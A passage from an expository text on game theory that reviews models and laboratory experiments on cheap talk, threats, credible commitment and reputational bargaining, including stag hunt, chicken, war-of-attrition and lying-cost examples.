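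Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, turned this answer into a model. The speaker first makes clear which messages she is choosing between. If there is an equilibrium in which she would be truthful whichever one she sent, the listener must believe her message.

When Artemis talks about a future choice, she can say either "stag" or "rabbits". If Calliope believed either message, Artemis would do best to carry it out, so Calliope must believe whichever one she hears. Artemis can therefore secure 9 by saying "stag". She need not even say it, because both know that she could have. A more general result in the paper implies that talking about intentions also gives the speaker her favorite equilibrium in the battle of the sexes and in chicken, so "I will hold" would win 5.

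In the other version of the model, Artemis chooses privately, then talks, and then Calliope chooses. If Artemis has already chosen rabbits, she gets 7 by admitting it and 8 by saying "stag" if Calliope believes her. Calliope therefore need not believe her, and talk rules out none of the game's equilibria. Schlag and Vida describe this version as talk about past actions or "past irrevocable commitments".

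A speaker who adds "and I cannot change my mind" moves from the first kind of talk to the second. In the stag hunt, this weakens the message. The best argument for believing Artemis was that Calliope's trust would give Artemis a reason to hunt stag, but trust cannot influence a choice that is already fixed. In chicken, the addition removes the support that "I will hold" got from being self-committing. A driver already committed to yielding would still want the other driver to believe he was committed to holding. The added words would help in both games if the speaker could prove them, but without proof they only remove a reason to believe the speaker.

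In the battle of the sexes the addition does no harm, since if Pat were already committed to the fight, Pat would not want Chris at the opera. But Pat's announcement was credible without it, and Chris has no reason to believe the addition itself. Pat prefers the opera, so even if Pat could still switch to the fight, Pat would want Chris to think the choice was final. Baliga and Morris describe a similar temptation in a variant of their investment game. There, a low-cost speaker would prefer that neither firm invest, so he pretends to have high costs, which amounts to falsely claiming that he is bound.

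Talk about a past commitment can be more credible than talk about an intention. Schlag and Vida construct a game with three actions for each player, in which both players rank all outcomes in the same order. In every equilibrium, the speaker takes the best action with some probability, so she can never credibly announce that she will avoid it, which in their model makes talk about intentions useless. But once she has acted, she has no reason to misreport what she did, and talk then leads to the best outcome.

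The model's favorable result for stated intentions depends largely on its rule that the listener must believe whatever could be true in equilibrium. In Aumann's example, Artemis says "stag" but hunts rabbits because she doubts that Calliope will believe her, and the rule excludes that doubt. The rule also gives the listener a low payoff in chicken. A driver who trusts an honest "I will hold" gets 1, whereas Calliope gets 9 by trusting an honest Artemis. The driver would do better to make the announcement himself.

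### When both sides announce

If Pat announces the opera and Chris announces the fight, each statement is self-committing and self-signaling, but the couple will not spend the evening together if both follow through. Farrell and Rabin think that such announcements cancel out, leaving the couple like two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. It helps if both know who is in charge, though then probably only that person will speak. Pat cannot break the tie by adding "and I cannot change my mind", because Chris can add it too.

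More rounds of talk give the players more chances to agree, which limits what they can lose by arguing. Rabin showed in 1994 that with enough rounds, in every equilibrium he considers plausible, each player expects at least what they would get in the other's favorite equilibrium, because a player can always give up and say "you choose". In the battle of the sexes this guarantees each player 1, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they choose at random without talking. In the stag hunt it guarantees 9, since both have the same favorite. In chicken it guarantees only 1, which a driver can get without talking by yielding.

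Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, lets both players talk without limit. An announcement counts as credible only if it is close to a best reply either to what the other player has credibly announced or to a shared forecast of what the other will do. If the conversation settles, it settles on a Nash equilibrium, and players who avoid clearly inferior ways of talking reach an efficient one. In the stag hunt, both hunters would then hunt the stag. In chicken, however, it is efficient for either driver to hold while the other gives way, so the result does not determine who gives way.

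Two-way talk can convey something that one-way talk cannot. Baliga and Morris give an example in which each firm's cost of investing may be 10, 90 or 110, and each gains 1 if the other invests. In one equilibrium, firms with a cost of 90 send one message and all the others send another. When two middle-cost firms send matching messages, each has the certainty it needs that the other will invest. A firm with a cost of 110 never invests and cares only about how likely the other is to invest. It does not imitate the middle-cost firms because their message would give it a chance of 1/3, while its own gives it 1/2.

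In the model of limited reasoning, letting both players talk instead of one can help in the stag hunt but lead to disaster in chicken. According to Ellingsen and Östling, two-way talk gives hunters a higher average payoff than one-way talk if fewer than two thirds of them are one-step players and the rest reason two or three steps. If we apply their rules to chicken, a two-step driver expects the other to believe him, so he announces that he will drive straight and does so regardless of what the other says. When two such drivers meet, each expects the other to back down despite his announcement, and they collide.

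## What laboratory subjects do with announcements and threats

In theory, a single announcement should settle the battle of the sexes, may or may not help in the stag hunt, and should be worthless in a standoff. Economists and political scientists have tested predictions like these mostly on university students, who play for modest sums against strangers. In some conflicts the students respond to costless talk more than the theory predicts, and in others they learn to disregard it.

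### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared play without messages to play in which one player announced a choice, both did so once, or both did so over three rounds. Messages made subjects significantly more likely to reach an equilibrium, and they helped most when only one player sent them. Conflict was more common when both did, but one round of messages was still better than none, and three rounds were better than one.

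In the game of the opera and the prize fight, for example, Pat and Chris meet only 4/9 of the time in the equilibrium where they choose at random. If only one player can speak, the outcome depends only on which one it is, as the economist Gary Charness points out. If both can speak, rival announcements cancel out, as Farrell and Rabin expected, until one player gives in.

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, also found that subjects earned more when only one of the two players could talk. Each player's preferences were private in this version of the game, and subjects reported them truthfully about 80 percent of the time.

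A second speaker can help when the players want the same outcome but doubt each other. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) studied a game in which one choice was less risky but the other could bring both players more, as in the stag hunt. Subjects always reached the better equilibrium when both announced their plans, but not when only one did, because a lone speaker reassures her partner but hears nothing to reassure her. In a second game, which also offered a cooperative choice, announcements by one player increased play of the best equilibrium, while announcements by both did not reliably reduce failures to coordinate.

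### Announcing a choice already made

Aumann predicted that a player's message announcing the risky choice in a stag hunt would convey nothing. *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* describes Charness's test of this prediction. Without messages, subjects made the risky choice, which could benefit both players, 35 percent of the time. When the speaker sent a message announcing that choice before making it, the rate was 94 percent.

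In another version, the speaker chose first and then sent the message, and the listener knew this. The message became less credible, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from play without talk. Subjects trusted a stated intention much more than a report of a choice the speaker could no longer change. Farrell drew this distinction, and Schlag and Vida built it into their model.

The evidence is less clear when both players speak. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested a game like Aumann's with simultaneous messages, and their results were inconclusive.

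### "I will hold" in chicken

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had groups of 20 students play several games, including a mild version of chicken. Both players got 70 points if both yielded and 40 if both held. If only one held, that player got 80 and the other 50. Each point was a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar. Eighty subjects played ten rounds without messages, each time with a new opponent. Another 80 played with messages. From the second round on, one randomly chosen member of each pair announced a move.

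Subjects yielded less often after hearing "I will hold" (30 percent of the time) than without messages (about 53 percent). They yielded most often, 62 percent of the time, after hearing that the speaker would yield. The difference between the two messages was large but not statistically significant, since there were only four sessions to compare.

The listeners had good reason to hold, because speakers who announced that they would hold did so only 43 percent of the time, below the yield threshold of 1/2 for these payoffs. Given how listeners responded, a speaker who announced toughness could expect 52 points from holding and 56 from yielding. After a soft announcement, holding would have earned the speaker about 65 points and yielding about 62.

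Talk helped the players somewhat to avoid matching choices. Exactly one driver yielded in 53 percent of pairs with messages and 48 percent without. *Cheap talk in the game of chicken*, a master's thesis from Massey University with 180 participants, found no significant increase in equilibrium outcomes with either one speaker or two.

Duffy and Feltovich also tried showing a player's partner, instead of a message, the player's move in the previous round against someone else. In chicken, that earlier move matched the player's next move 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for messages. In their stag hunt, messages were the better guide, at 89 percent against 80. Messages in that game were self-signaling, because a player who planned to hunt rabbits would gain nothing by persuading her partner to hunt the stag.

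*Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006) reports a later experiment with 240 subjects, in which listeners saw both the speaker's message and the speaker's previous move. Outcomes were generally at least as good as with either one alone when the two agreed, but about as poor as with no information when they conflicted. In half the sessions, listeners also saw what the speaker had told the previous opponent, which could expose a lie, and speakers in those sessions were more truthful.

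### "I will hold whatever you do"

An experiment in Granada comes closer to the standoff example. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar (2010), in *Never Retreat, Never Surrender*, had 144 students play for euros. Each player got 5 if both yielded and 2 if both held. If only one held, that player got 8 and the other got 4. The speaker first fixed a rule for responding to the listener's move, such as "hold whatever you do" or "hold if you yield, and yield if you hold". The listener then chose a move.

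In the first of three conditions, there were no messages. In the second, the speaker could show the listener the rule he had actually fixed, so his commitment came with proof. In the third, he could send a message claiming any rule, whether or not he had fixed it. Subjects played once and then, to their surprise, ten more times, each with a different partner. The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached each outcome.

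| | First game: only speaker holds | Last game: only speaker holds | Last game: only listener holds | Last game: both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 47 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| **Proven rule** | 48 | 62 | 7 | 7 |
| **Bare claim** | 46 | 14 | 68 | 14 |

In the first game even a provable commitment gave speakers no clear advantage. They had to learn to use it. In the first five repetitions, about half of those who could prove their rule chose to hold whatever happened, and in the last five 71 percent did. Bare claims were a poor substitute. By the end they mostly produced the outcome that the listener liked best, though speakers still averaged 4.3 euros, compared with 3.6 when nobody could talk, because there were fewer collisions. (The condition without messages had only 15 pairs.)

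Speakers often lied. Among those who sent a message that need not be true, 32 percent claimed that they would hold whatever the listener did, and only 29 percent of these claims were true. The claim carried some information, since only 20 percent of all speakers who sent messages had chosen that rule, but far too little to reach the yield threshold, which in this game is (8 − 4)/(8 − 2), or about 0.67. Given the rules these speakers had actually chosen, a listener who heard the claim could expect about 5.90 euros from holding and 4.10 from yielding. More speakers promised to answer yielding with yielding and holding with holding, but only one in six of those promises was true.

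Only 27 percent of listeners who received one of these messages yielded, and yielding became less common as they gained experience. The payoffs alone gave listeners enough reason to hold. Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar think that listeners held to punish liars, which may be part of the explanation.

Announcements had little effect in a market with many players either. In *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals In Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* (2004), eighty subjects could signal their intentions before deciding whether to enter a market of limited capacity. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports that the subjects exaggerated their intention to enter without influencing the others.

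### Threats to punish

Bare threats work better when the speaker threatens to punish a greedy act. Experiments usually test this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) used a version in which each side had private information and could later discover the other's lies. False claims, and threats the speaker had no material reason to carry out, changed both offers and responses. Responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones and were also more likely to reject low ones. Tingley and Walter read the results as showing that such talk brought a short-term gain, but that those who lied were later punished.

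Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, studied 294 subjects in a simpler game. In one of five versions, the first player can share, keeping $7 and giving the second player $13, or grab, which leaves $17 for herself and $3 for him. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her by destroying both players' payoffs. Across the versions, his payoff from accepting ranged from $1 to $5. Subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners and were paid for one of them. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first any written message before she chose, so he was the speaker and she was the listener.

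More than half the messages contained a threat to punish. In the simple form of the game, listeners shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after other messages. When listeners grabbed instead, speakers who had threatened to punish did so 43 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for speakers who had not. In a second form, the speaker could write only after the listener had made a first move toward grabbing. Threats were about as effective there, and speakers carried them out about as often.

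Listeners took into account what punishing would cost the speaker. Talk raised the share who gave way from 68 to 85 percent when punishing would cost him $1, and from 8 to 25 percent when it would cost him $5. But after reading the messages in the simple form of the game, listeners overestimated the danger. On average they put the probability of punishment at 60 percent, while speakers put their own probability of punishing at 45 percent. Without messages, the figures were much closer, at 41 and 38 percent. In the version with $7 and $17, a listener who cares only about money should give way if the probability of punishment is above 10/17, or about 59 percent. Talk therefore raised listeners' average estimate to about this threshold, while speakers' average estimate remained well below it.

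Listeners in this experiment did not learn to ignore the messages. In the sessions with messages, sharing became more common over the 20 rounds. The messages increased speakers' earnings and reduced listeners' earnings.

### Threatening a series of rivals

Tingley and Walter tested whether private threats can deter. In their game a defender meets eight entrants one after another, and each entrant decides whether to challenge him. One defender in three is strong, meaning he prefers to fight a challenger and so is in effect bound to do it. A weak defender gets 160 points by giving way and 70 by fighting. Later entrants see how he treated earlier ones, so a weak defender may want to fight early to appear strong.

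Sixteen entrants and 16 defenders played this game five times without messages. They then played it with the defender required to state, in a message only the current entrant could see, whether he would fight. Defenders said they would in 91 percent of cases. Among first entrants, 83 percent challenged when there were no messages, but only 38 percent did so after a threat. From the third entrant on, when entrants had more of the defender's behavior to go by, threats no longer deterred challenges to a defender who had not yet backed down.

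Defenders in the weak role also fought more often when they could send messages. On average, they were about 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first entrant, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Those who had already backed down once fought later entrants 17 percent of the time with messages, compared with less than 3 percent without.

The sixteen entrants were not necessarily gullible. According to the standard theory of this game, even weak defenders should fight the first entrants, so those entrants should stay out whether or not anybody threatens them. The threat moved both entrants and defenders closer to this behavior. Learning could have had the same effect, since every subject played without messages first. Tingley and Walter reply that entrants' behavior changed very little over the five repetitions without messages. Defenders' behavior did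 change after the first repetition, so Tingley and Walter excluded that repetition when they compared defenders with and without messages.

They suggest that a threat shows the entrant that the defender understands the game. But nearly all defenders threatened. If 91 percent of defenders send a message, then by Bayes's rule it can multiply the probability of any trait by at most 1/0.91, an increase of about a tenth. The probability that a defender is strong, for example, could rise from 0.33 to no more than 0.37. Unless threats were much rarer at the first meeting than overall, entrants could not have learned much from them about which defenders were shrewd either.

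### Naive listeners

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, offers a different explanation that starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before they landed in Normandy. Fully rational Germans would have ignored any costless message about the landing, so Crawford supposes that some people follow simple rules. Some speakers always tell the truth and some always lie, while some listeners believe whatever they hear and others assume the opposite. The remaining players are fully rational and know how common each rule is.

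A rational speaker then chooses the message that will mislead the most common kind of naive listener. In some of the main cases, rational players exploit the naive ones without being fooled themselves. Likewise, in the standoff example, if one listener in four believes any claim to be bound and the rest hold, a flexible speaker raises his expected payoff from 1 to 2 by making the claim. He loses nothing by making it, so he does so even if believers are rare.

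This fits the first entrants in Tingley and Walter's experiment fairly well, if about half of those who would otherwise have challenged believed the threat. It also fits the fading effect, since later entrants had better evidence than words. But it does not explain why weak defenders fought more often after threatening. It also does not fit the first game in Granada, where subjects were just as inexperienced and speakers with bare claims did no better than those without messages.

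Duffy and Feltovich's chicken results are harder still to explain by naive belief. A listener who believes "I will hold" should yield, and Ellingsen and Östling's model of limited reasoning predicts the same. Most listeners held instead, although they had already played at least one round and the model describes people new to a game. Listeners who assume the opposite of what they hear would hold in chicken, but in the stag hunt they would hunt rabbits when their partner said "stag". In that game, 98 percent of listeners who heard "stag" hunted the stag.

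A tendency to treat others as they propose to treat you better fits how subjects behaved in both games. It also fits Duffy and Feltovich's results for the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Listeners still cooperated 50 percent of the time after a promise to cooperate, but 16 percent of the time after an announcement of defection. If subjects do have this tendency, an announcement of toughness can make a listener less willing to yield even if he believes it.

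### Anger and keeping one's word

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain their own results by anger. In their model, a player is frustrated when the best payoff still available falls short of what he expected, and frustration makes him willing to pay to hurt the other player. His utility is

own payoff − *θ* × frustration × other's payoff,

where *θ* measures how prone he is to anger. Suppose that a speaker threatens to punish and then expects the listener to share, which would bring him $13. If she grabs, the most he can get is $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting gives him 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17, and punishing gives him 0. He punishes if *θ* is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he had expected her to grab all along, he would not be frustrated and would take the $3.

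So a costless threat can create part of the commitment it describes by raising the speaker's own expectations, but the measured effect is modest. In the simple form of the game, the possibility of sending messages raised speakers' planned probability of punishing by 7 percentage points. That probability was 25 points higher among speakers who threatened than among those who did not, but part of this larger gap probably reflects who chose to threaten, and when. The same speaker was more likely to punish in rounds when he had threatened, though he may have threatened only when he already meant to punish.

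Anger is also a doubtful explanation for how Tingley and Walter's defenders behaved. They had to decide whether to fight before they knew whether the entrant would challenge them, so nothing had yet frustrated them. They may have wanted to be consistent, or disliked breaking their word.

An experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson gives some reason to doubt that people generally feel bound by their threats. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, report that subjects in that experiment tended to keep their promises but not to carry out their threats. Only five subjects who made threats had occasion to carry them out, and one did.

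## Obstinate bargainers and the speakers who imitate them

In the standoff example, a flexible speaker has to reveal himself as soon as the listener holds firm. In a strike or a lawsuit, he can keep refusing for weeks. Both sides lose something by waiting, and some flexible speakers give up along the way, so a speaker who is still refusing after a month is more likely to be bound than he was at the start. Continued refusal is persuasive only if the listener thinks that some bargainers, even if very few, really are immovable.

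Economists call an immovable bargainer an obstinate type. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) define this type as one who always demands a fixed share of whatever the two sides are dividing, accepts any offer at least that large, and rejects every smaller one. They call this behavior irrational, but a delegate with instructions that cannot be changed would behave the same way.

### A war of attrition

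Suppose two sides are dividing a surplus worth 1, and each is obstinate with a small probability that both know. The obstinate types demand shares *α*₁ and *α*₂, which add up to more than 1. A flexible bargainer makes the same demand as his obstinate type, because any other demand would reveal that he is flexible. The opening demands, like bare claims, therefore don't change either side's belief about the other. Either side can then concede at any moment and take the share that the other's demand leaves.

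Consider whether the first side should wait a little longer. Conceding now would bring it 1 − *α*₂, and waiting costs it interest on that amount at its discount rate *r*₁. If the second side concedes in the meantime, the first gets *α*₁ instead, a gain of *α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1. With *λ*₂ for the rate at which the second side concedes, the first side is indifferent when

*r*₁(1 − *α*₂) = *λ*₂(*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1), so that *λ*₂ = *r*₁(1 − *α*₂) / (*α*₁ + *α*₂ − 1).

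Swapping the subscripts gives the first side's rate. In equilibrium, each side concedes at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. If the second side conceded more slowly, a flexible first side would give up at once, and if it conceded faster, a flexible first side would wait.

Only flexible bargainers concede. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a side still holding out is obstinate equals its prior divided by the probability that it would have held out this long. If a side with prior *z* concedes at rate *λ*, this probability (its reputation) grows as *ze*^(*λt*) and reaches certainty at time

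*T* = −ln *z* / *λ*.

Both sides must reach certainty at the same moment. If the first side reached it earlier, a flexible second side would concede immediately. The first, foreseeing this, would stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate. So the side that would take longer must catch up by conceding at the start with some probability.

### A strike with two demands for 60 percent

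Suppose a union and a company each demand 0.6 of the surplus. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 a week, so each week of delay lowers the value of a deal by about a tenth. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2, or 0.2 a week. The union is obstinate with probability 0.1 and the company with probability 0.01. Starting from these priors, if neither conceded, the company would become certain that the union is obstinate after about 11.5 weeks, and the union would become certain that the company is after about 23.0.

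The company is therefore the weaker side, and it concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. If it does not concede, the probability that it is obstinate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the same as the union's, and the two probabilities then rise together.

| Weeks without a concession | Probability that each side is obstinate | Flexible unions still holding out | Surplus left after the cost of delay |
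|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.27 | 30% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 4% | 37% |
| 11.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 32% |

A flexible union expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible company expects 0.4. Nine in ten potential strikes are settled before they begin. In one case in a thousand, both sides are obstinate and never agree.

The union's leader might add, "and we cannot go any lower." A flexible leader would say it too, so the company would still put the probability that the union is obstinate at 0.1. The announcement only tells the company which position he means to defend. It becomes more believable as he passes up chances to settle, but almost two thirds of the surplus is gone by the time the company thinks it 74 percent likely that he is bound. The company's own reputation for obstinacy jumps at the start without delay, but this also comes from refusing to settle, at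 a point when nearly every flexible company would have given in.

Imitating an obstinate bargainer doesn't always help. If both priors were 0.1, neither side would concede at once, and each flexible side would expect 0.4, the same as it would get by conceding immediately. On average, delay would waste at least a fifth of the surplus.

If the company were known to be flexible, its prior would be zero and, by the formula, it would concede at once with certainty, even if the union's prior were only one in a thousand. In the standoff example a listener would hold at any prior below 0.8, but here a flexible speaker can keep refusing. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains the result, which Roger Myerson proved in 1991 for bargainers who take turns making offers. A listener refuses a demand only if he expects the speaker to give it up soon. Each time the speaker does not,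 the listener becomes more confident that the speaker is bound, and this can happen only so many times before the listener is sure. If offers are frequent, this process takes almost no time, so a listener who foresees the end concedes at the beginning.

A side that softens its demand in the middle of a dispute has in effect conceded, because it has shown that it is flexible while its opponent may still be obstinate. Abreu and Gul use this to prove that the order and timing of offers hardly matter so long as both sides can make them often. Actual bargainers react less strongly to a softened demand. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that in early experiments by Roth and Malouf, small changes in a demand did not lead to immediate agreement.

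### How much to insist on

If obstinate bargainers differ in what they demand, a flexible bargainer can choose which of them to imitate. The more often flexible bargainers make a particular demand, the weaker it is as evidence of obstinacy, which limits how many will make it.

A greedy demand is also harder to make credible. Suppose each side is obstinate with probability 0.01, and one demands 0.6 while the other demands 0.5. While they wait, the greedier side loses interest on the 0.5 it would get by conceding, and the more modest side loses interest on only 0.4. The modest side therefore has to concede faster to keep its opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding, at a rate of 0.5 a week against 0.4 for the greedier side. The greedier side's reputation for obstinacy therefore grows more slowly, and it has to concede at once with probability 0.60. If each side is obstinate with probability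 one in a million, that figure rises to 0.94, because reputations take longer to build and the difference in growth rates has more time to accumulate.

Abreu and Gul show that as obstinate types become very rare on both sides, delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience, provided the types make a wide enough range of demands. Each side's share is inversely proportional to its discount rate, so two equally patient bargainers get half each. So a remote possibility of obstinacy can settle a negotiation without giving either side an advantage.

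These results depend on what else the bargainers can do and on which obstinate types exist. Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that imitation can stop altogether if both sides can leave. If the other side would get more by leaving than by accepting the obstinate demand, convincing it that one is obstinate only drives it away. The bound speaker had the same problem in the earlier version of the standoff, where the listener believed him and left. Fanning and Wolitzky think this matters most when the only obstinate types are rather aggressive, since accepting a more moderate demand may still be better than leaving.

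Some bargainers may also insist for a long time and then give in to anything. If the listener thinks they are more common than truly obstinate ones, he has a reason to wait them out. Wolitzky (2011) proved, in a related model of repeated games with binding contracts, that when listeners cannot immediately tell different committed types apart, almost any efficient division that gives each side its minimum can be an equilibrium. The outcome then depends on how common each type is. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025), stubborn bargainers choose the demand they will stick to. Any feasible payoff is possible in equilibrium when these bargainers are rare, but when they are common, the sides either agree immediately or face long delays.

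### Attempts at commitment that may fail

Abreu and Gul's obstinate types are bound from the start. In other models, everyone starts flexible and tries to become bound, but the attempt may fail. Vincent Crawford developed one such model in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed another in 2008.

A simple case shows why both sides may try to commit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If only one side succeeds, it takes the whole surplus. If neither succeeds, they split it equally. If both succeed, the talks break down and they get nothing.

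| | Other side tries | Other side does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected share from trying** | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| **Expected share from not trying** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other side does. So both try, each expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get if neither tried, and a quarter of negotiations fail. In this example, trying remains the better choice at any success rate below 100%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, talks break down with probability *q*².

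An attempt in this sense is an action that may bind the person who takes it. A negotiator who merely says he has made an attempt is only making another bare claim. Even from a genuine attempt, the listener learns little if the speaker states his demand before he knows whether the attempt will bind him. The listener can then infer only the general success rate of attempts, and he has to see what the speaker does.

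If bargainers whose attempts failed can still hold out, the risk of losing a war of attrition can restrain their demands. Kambe combined the two approaches in a 1999 model in which each side names a demand, may then become bound to it without the other side seeing this, and enters the kind of contest that Abreu and Gul describe. Fanning and Wolitzky report that in equilibrium the two demands add up to exactly the whole and would make both sides' reputations reach certainty at the same time. With the discount rates and probabilities of the strike example, the union would ask for 2/3 and the company for 1/3, and they would agree at once. The union is ten times as likely to be bound but gets only twice the share, because reputations grow exponentially and a head start in probability therefore saves time only in proportion to its logarithm.

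In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) gave laboratory subjects irrevocable commitments that always took effect. One subject proposed how to divide 12 euros and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A responder who could commit in advance to a minimum should have insisted on 10 euros, but most insisted on about half. When both subjects could commit at the same time, most still chose about half, and in the later rounds almost every pair agreed. Because these commitments never failed, the experiment does not test the role of chance. The subjects could have committed to incompatible demands, but a shared idea of a fair division seems to have prevented it.

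### Announcing a bargaining posture

In the models so far, each side knows how likely the other is to be bound and correctly predicts how it will behave. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops most of this. The speaker publicly announces a path of demands, called a posture, and then becomes bound to it with probability at least *ε*. She knows only that the listener is rational and gives this possibility a probability of at least *ε*. Wolitzky asks what share she can guarantee herself, however unfavorable the listener's other beliefs may be. If only she can become bound, the answer is

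1 / (1 − ln *ε*).

This is about 30 percent of the surplus if *ε* is one in ten, 13 percent if it is one in a thousand, and 7 percent if it is one in a million.

The guarantee is large relative to *ε* because a modest demand builds credibility fast. A listener who rejects a modest demand gives up a lot, so he must expect the speaker to concede much more very soon. When she doesn't, he quickly comes to think she is bound. She could speed this up by asking for less, but then he might accept, leaving her with less than the guaranteed share.

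The best posture therefore starts at the guaranteed share and adds interest for any delay. With a discount rate of 0.1 a week and *ε* at 0.1, the speaker asks for 30 percent at first, 50 percent after five weeks, and everything after about twelve weeks. If she had to keep her demand constant, her best choice would be about 25 percent. That would guarantee her a payoff of only about 12 percent, because the listener could delay. Wolitzky notes that some real demands grow this way, such as interest on damages before a court's judgment and a union's claim to pay for strike days.

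The formula gives the speaker's minimum payoff, and almost any higher payoff is also possible if the listener's beliefs are more favorable to the speaker. The announcement has value only because it might bind the speaker, or because the listener thinks it might. In Wolitzky's interpretation, the observable circumstances that Schelling discussed, such as public statements that would be embarrassing to retract, raise *ε*. As *ε* goes to zero, the minimum payoff also falls to zero, but slowly.

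### Planted obstinate bargainers in the laboratory

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model by having some subjects bargain with an obstinate opponent, a computer that never moved from a fixed demand. Two players each named a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each could hold out or concede as time passed. Subjects who didn't know whether they faced a person or the computer made the computer's demand more often than subjects in a control condition who always faced people. Embrey and colleagues also found signs of complementary types, bargainers who ask only for what an obstinate opponent would leave. But many subjects demanded an equal split, and disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts.

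In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) had 272 subjects take turns making offers and let them change their demands. The surplus shrank by a tenth after each round. In two of the four main conditions, subjects had a 25 percent chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70 percent, and everybody knew this. In one condition with robots and one without, subjects could also leave and take a third of the surplus, slightly more than the robot would have left them. The figures below exclude the first three games.

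| | Nobody can leave | Either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| **With robots: human opening demands of 70 percent** | 45% | 13% |
| **Without robots: opening demands above two thirds** | 11% | 10% |

When robots were present and subjects could not leave the bargaining, many subjects imitated the robots. The option to leave nearly eliminated the imitation, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts. The option didn't make bargaining more efficient, because subjects also walked away from offers they would have done better to accept. Heggedal and colleagues attribute these exits to a dislike of unequal divisions.

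They estimate that 10 to 13 percent of their human subjects were themselves obstinate, since they kept making demands that opponents routinely refused. This share is about equal to the union's prior in the strike example. In the condition without robots or a way to leave, half of those who opened by demanding more than two thirds demanded that much again on their next turn.

Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, also planted obstinate bargainers in their experiment. Men imitated these bargainers more than women did when subjects did not know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when subjects knew it. Pairs of men took longer to agree than other pairs.

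Heggedal and colleagues' conditions without robots raise a problem for applying the theory outside the laboratory. About one subject in ten seems to have been obstinate there too, so the others had somebody to imitate, but the option to leave made almost no difference to how many did so. The researchers suggest that without the robots, subjects had no shared idea of how common obstinate bargainers were or what they would demand. A speaker who holds out needs the listener to have some such idea, because Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

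## Speakers who dislike lying

The pooling result assumes that a flexible speaker doesn't mind saying "I am bound" when it is false, but many people do. A lying cost is the economists' term for what a speaker loses by saying something false, apart from its consequences. It may come from conscience or, in a machine, from design, and even a small one changes the standoff.

### One flexible speaker in sixteen

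Suppose the prior is 0.2 and a false claim costs a flexible speaker *c* points, whether or not it works. Bound speakers all say truthfully that they are bound. A flexible speaker who keeps quiet therefore gives himself away, the listener holds, and he gets 1. If he lies and the listener yields with probability *y*, he gets

1 + 4*y* − *c*.

When *c* is below 4, some flexible speakers lie in equilibrium and others don't. If none lied, the listener would yield to every claim, and a lie would bring 5 − *c*, which is more than the 1 a speaker gets by not lying. If all of them lied, a claim would leave the listener's belief at 0.2, so the listener would hold and a lie would bring only 1 − *c*. For some to lie and others not to, both choices must have the same expected payoff. This requires 4*y* = *c*, where *y* is the probability that the listener yields to a claim, so the listener yields with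 probability *c*/4.

A listener who sometimes yields and sometimes holds must be indifferent between the two, so the belief after a claim must be exactly 0.8. If a share *f* of flexible speakers lie, Bayes's rule gives

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*f*) = 0.8,

and *f* is 1/16.

If lying lowers a speaker's payoff by 1, the listener yields to one claim in four, and a bound speaker's expected payoff is 1.25, compared with 0 when the listener ignores costless claims. If lying lowers the payoff by 3, the listener yields to three claims in four, and a bound speaker's expected payoff is 3.75. In both cases, one in sixteen flexible speakers lies, because that share depends only on the prior and the listener's payoffs.

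This does not help the listener. He hears a claim a quarter of the time and then expects 1. The rest of the time he gets 5, so his average is 4, the same as without talk. He benefits only when *c* is above 4. A flexible speaker's dislike of lying then outweighs anything a lie could gain him, so he never lies, and the listener can safely yield to every claim. The listener's average rises to 4.2, and a bound speaker gets the full 5.

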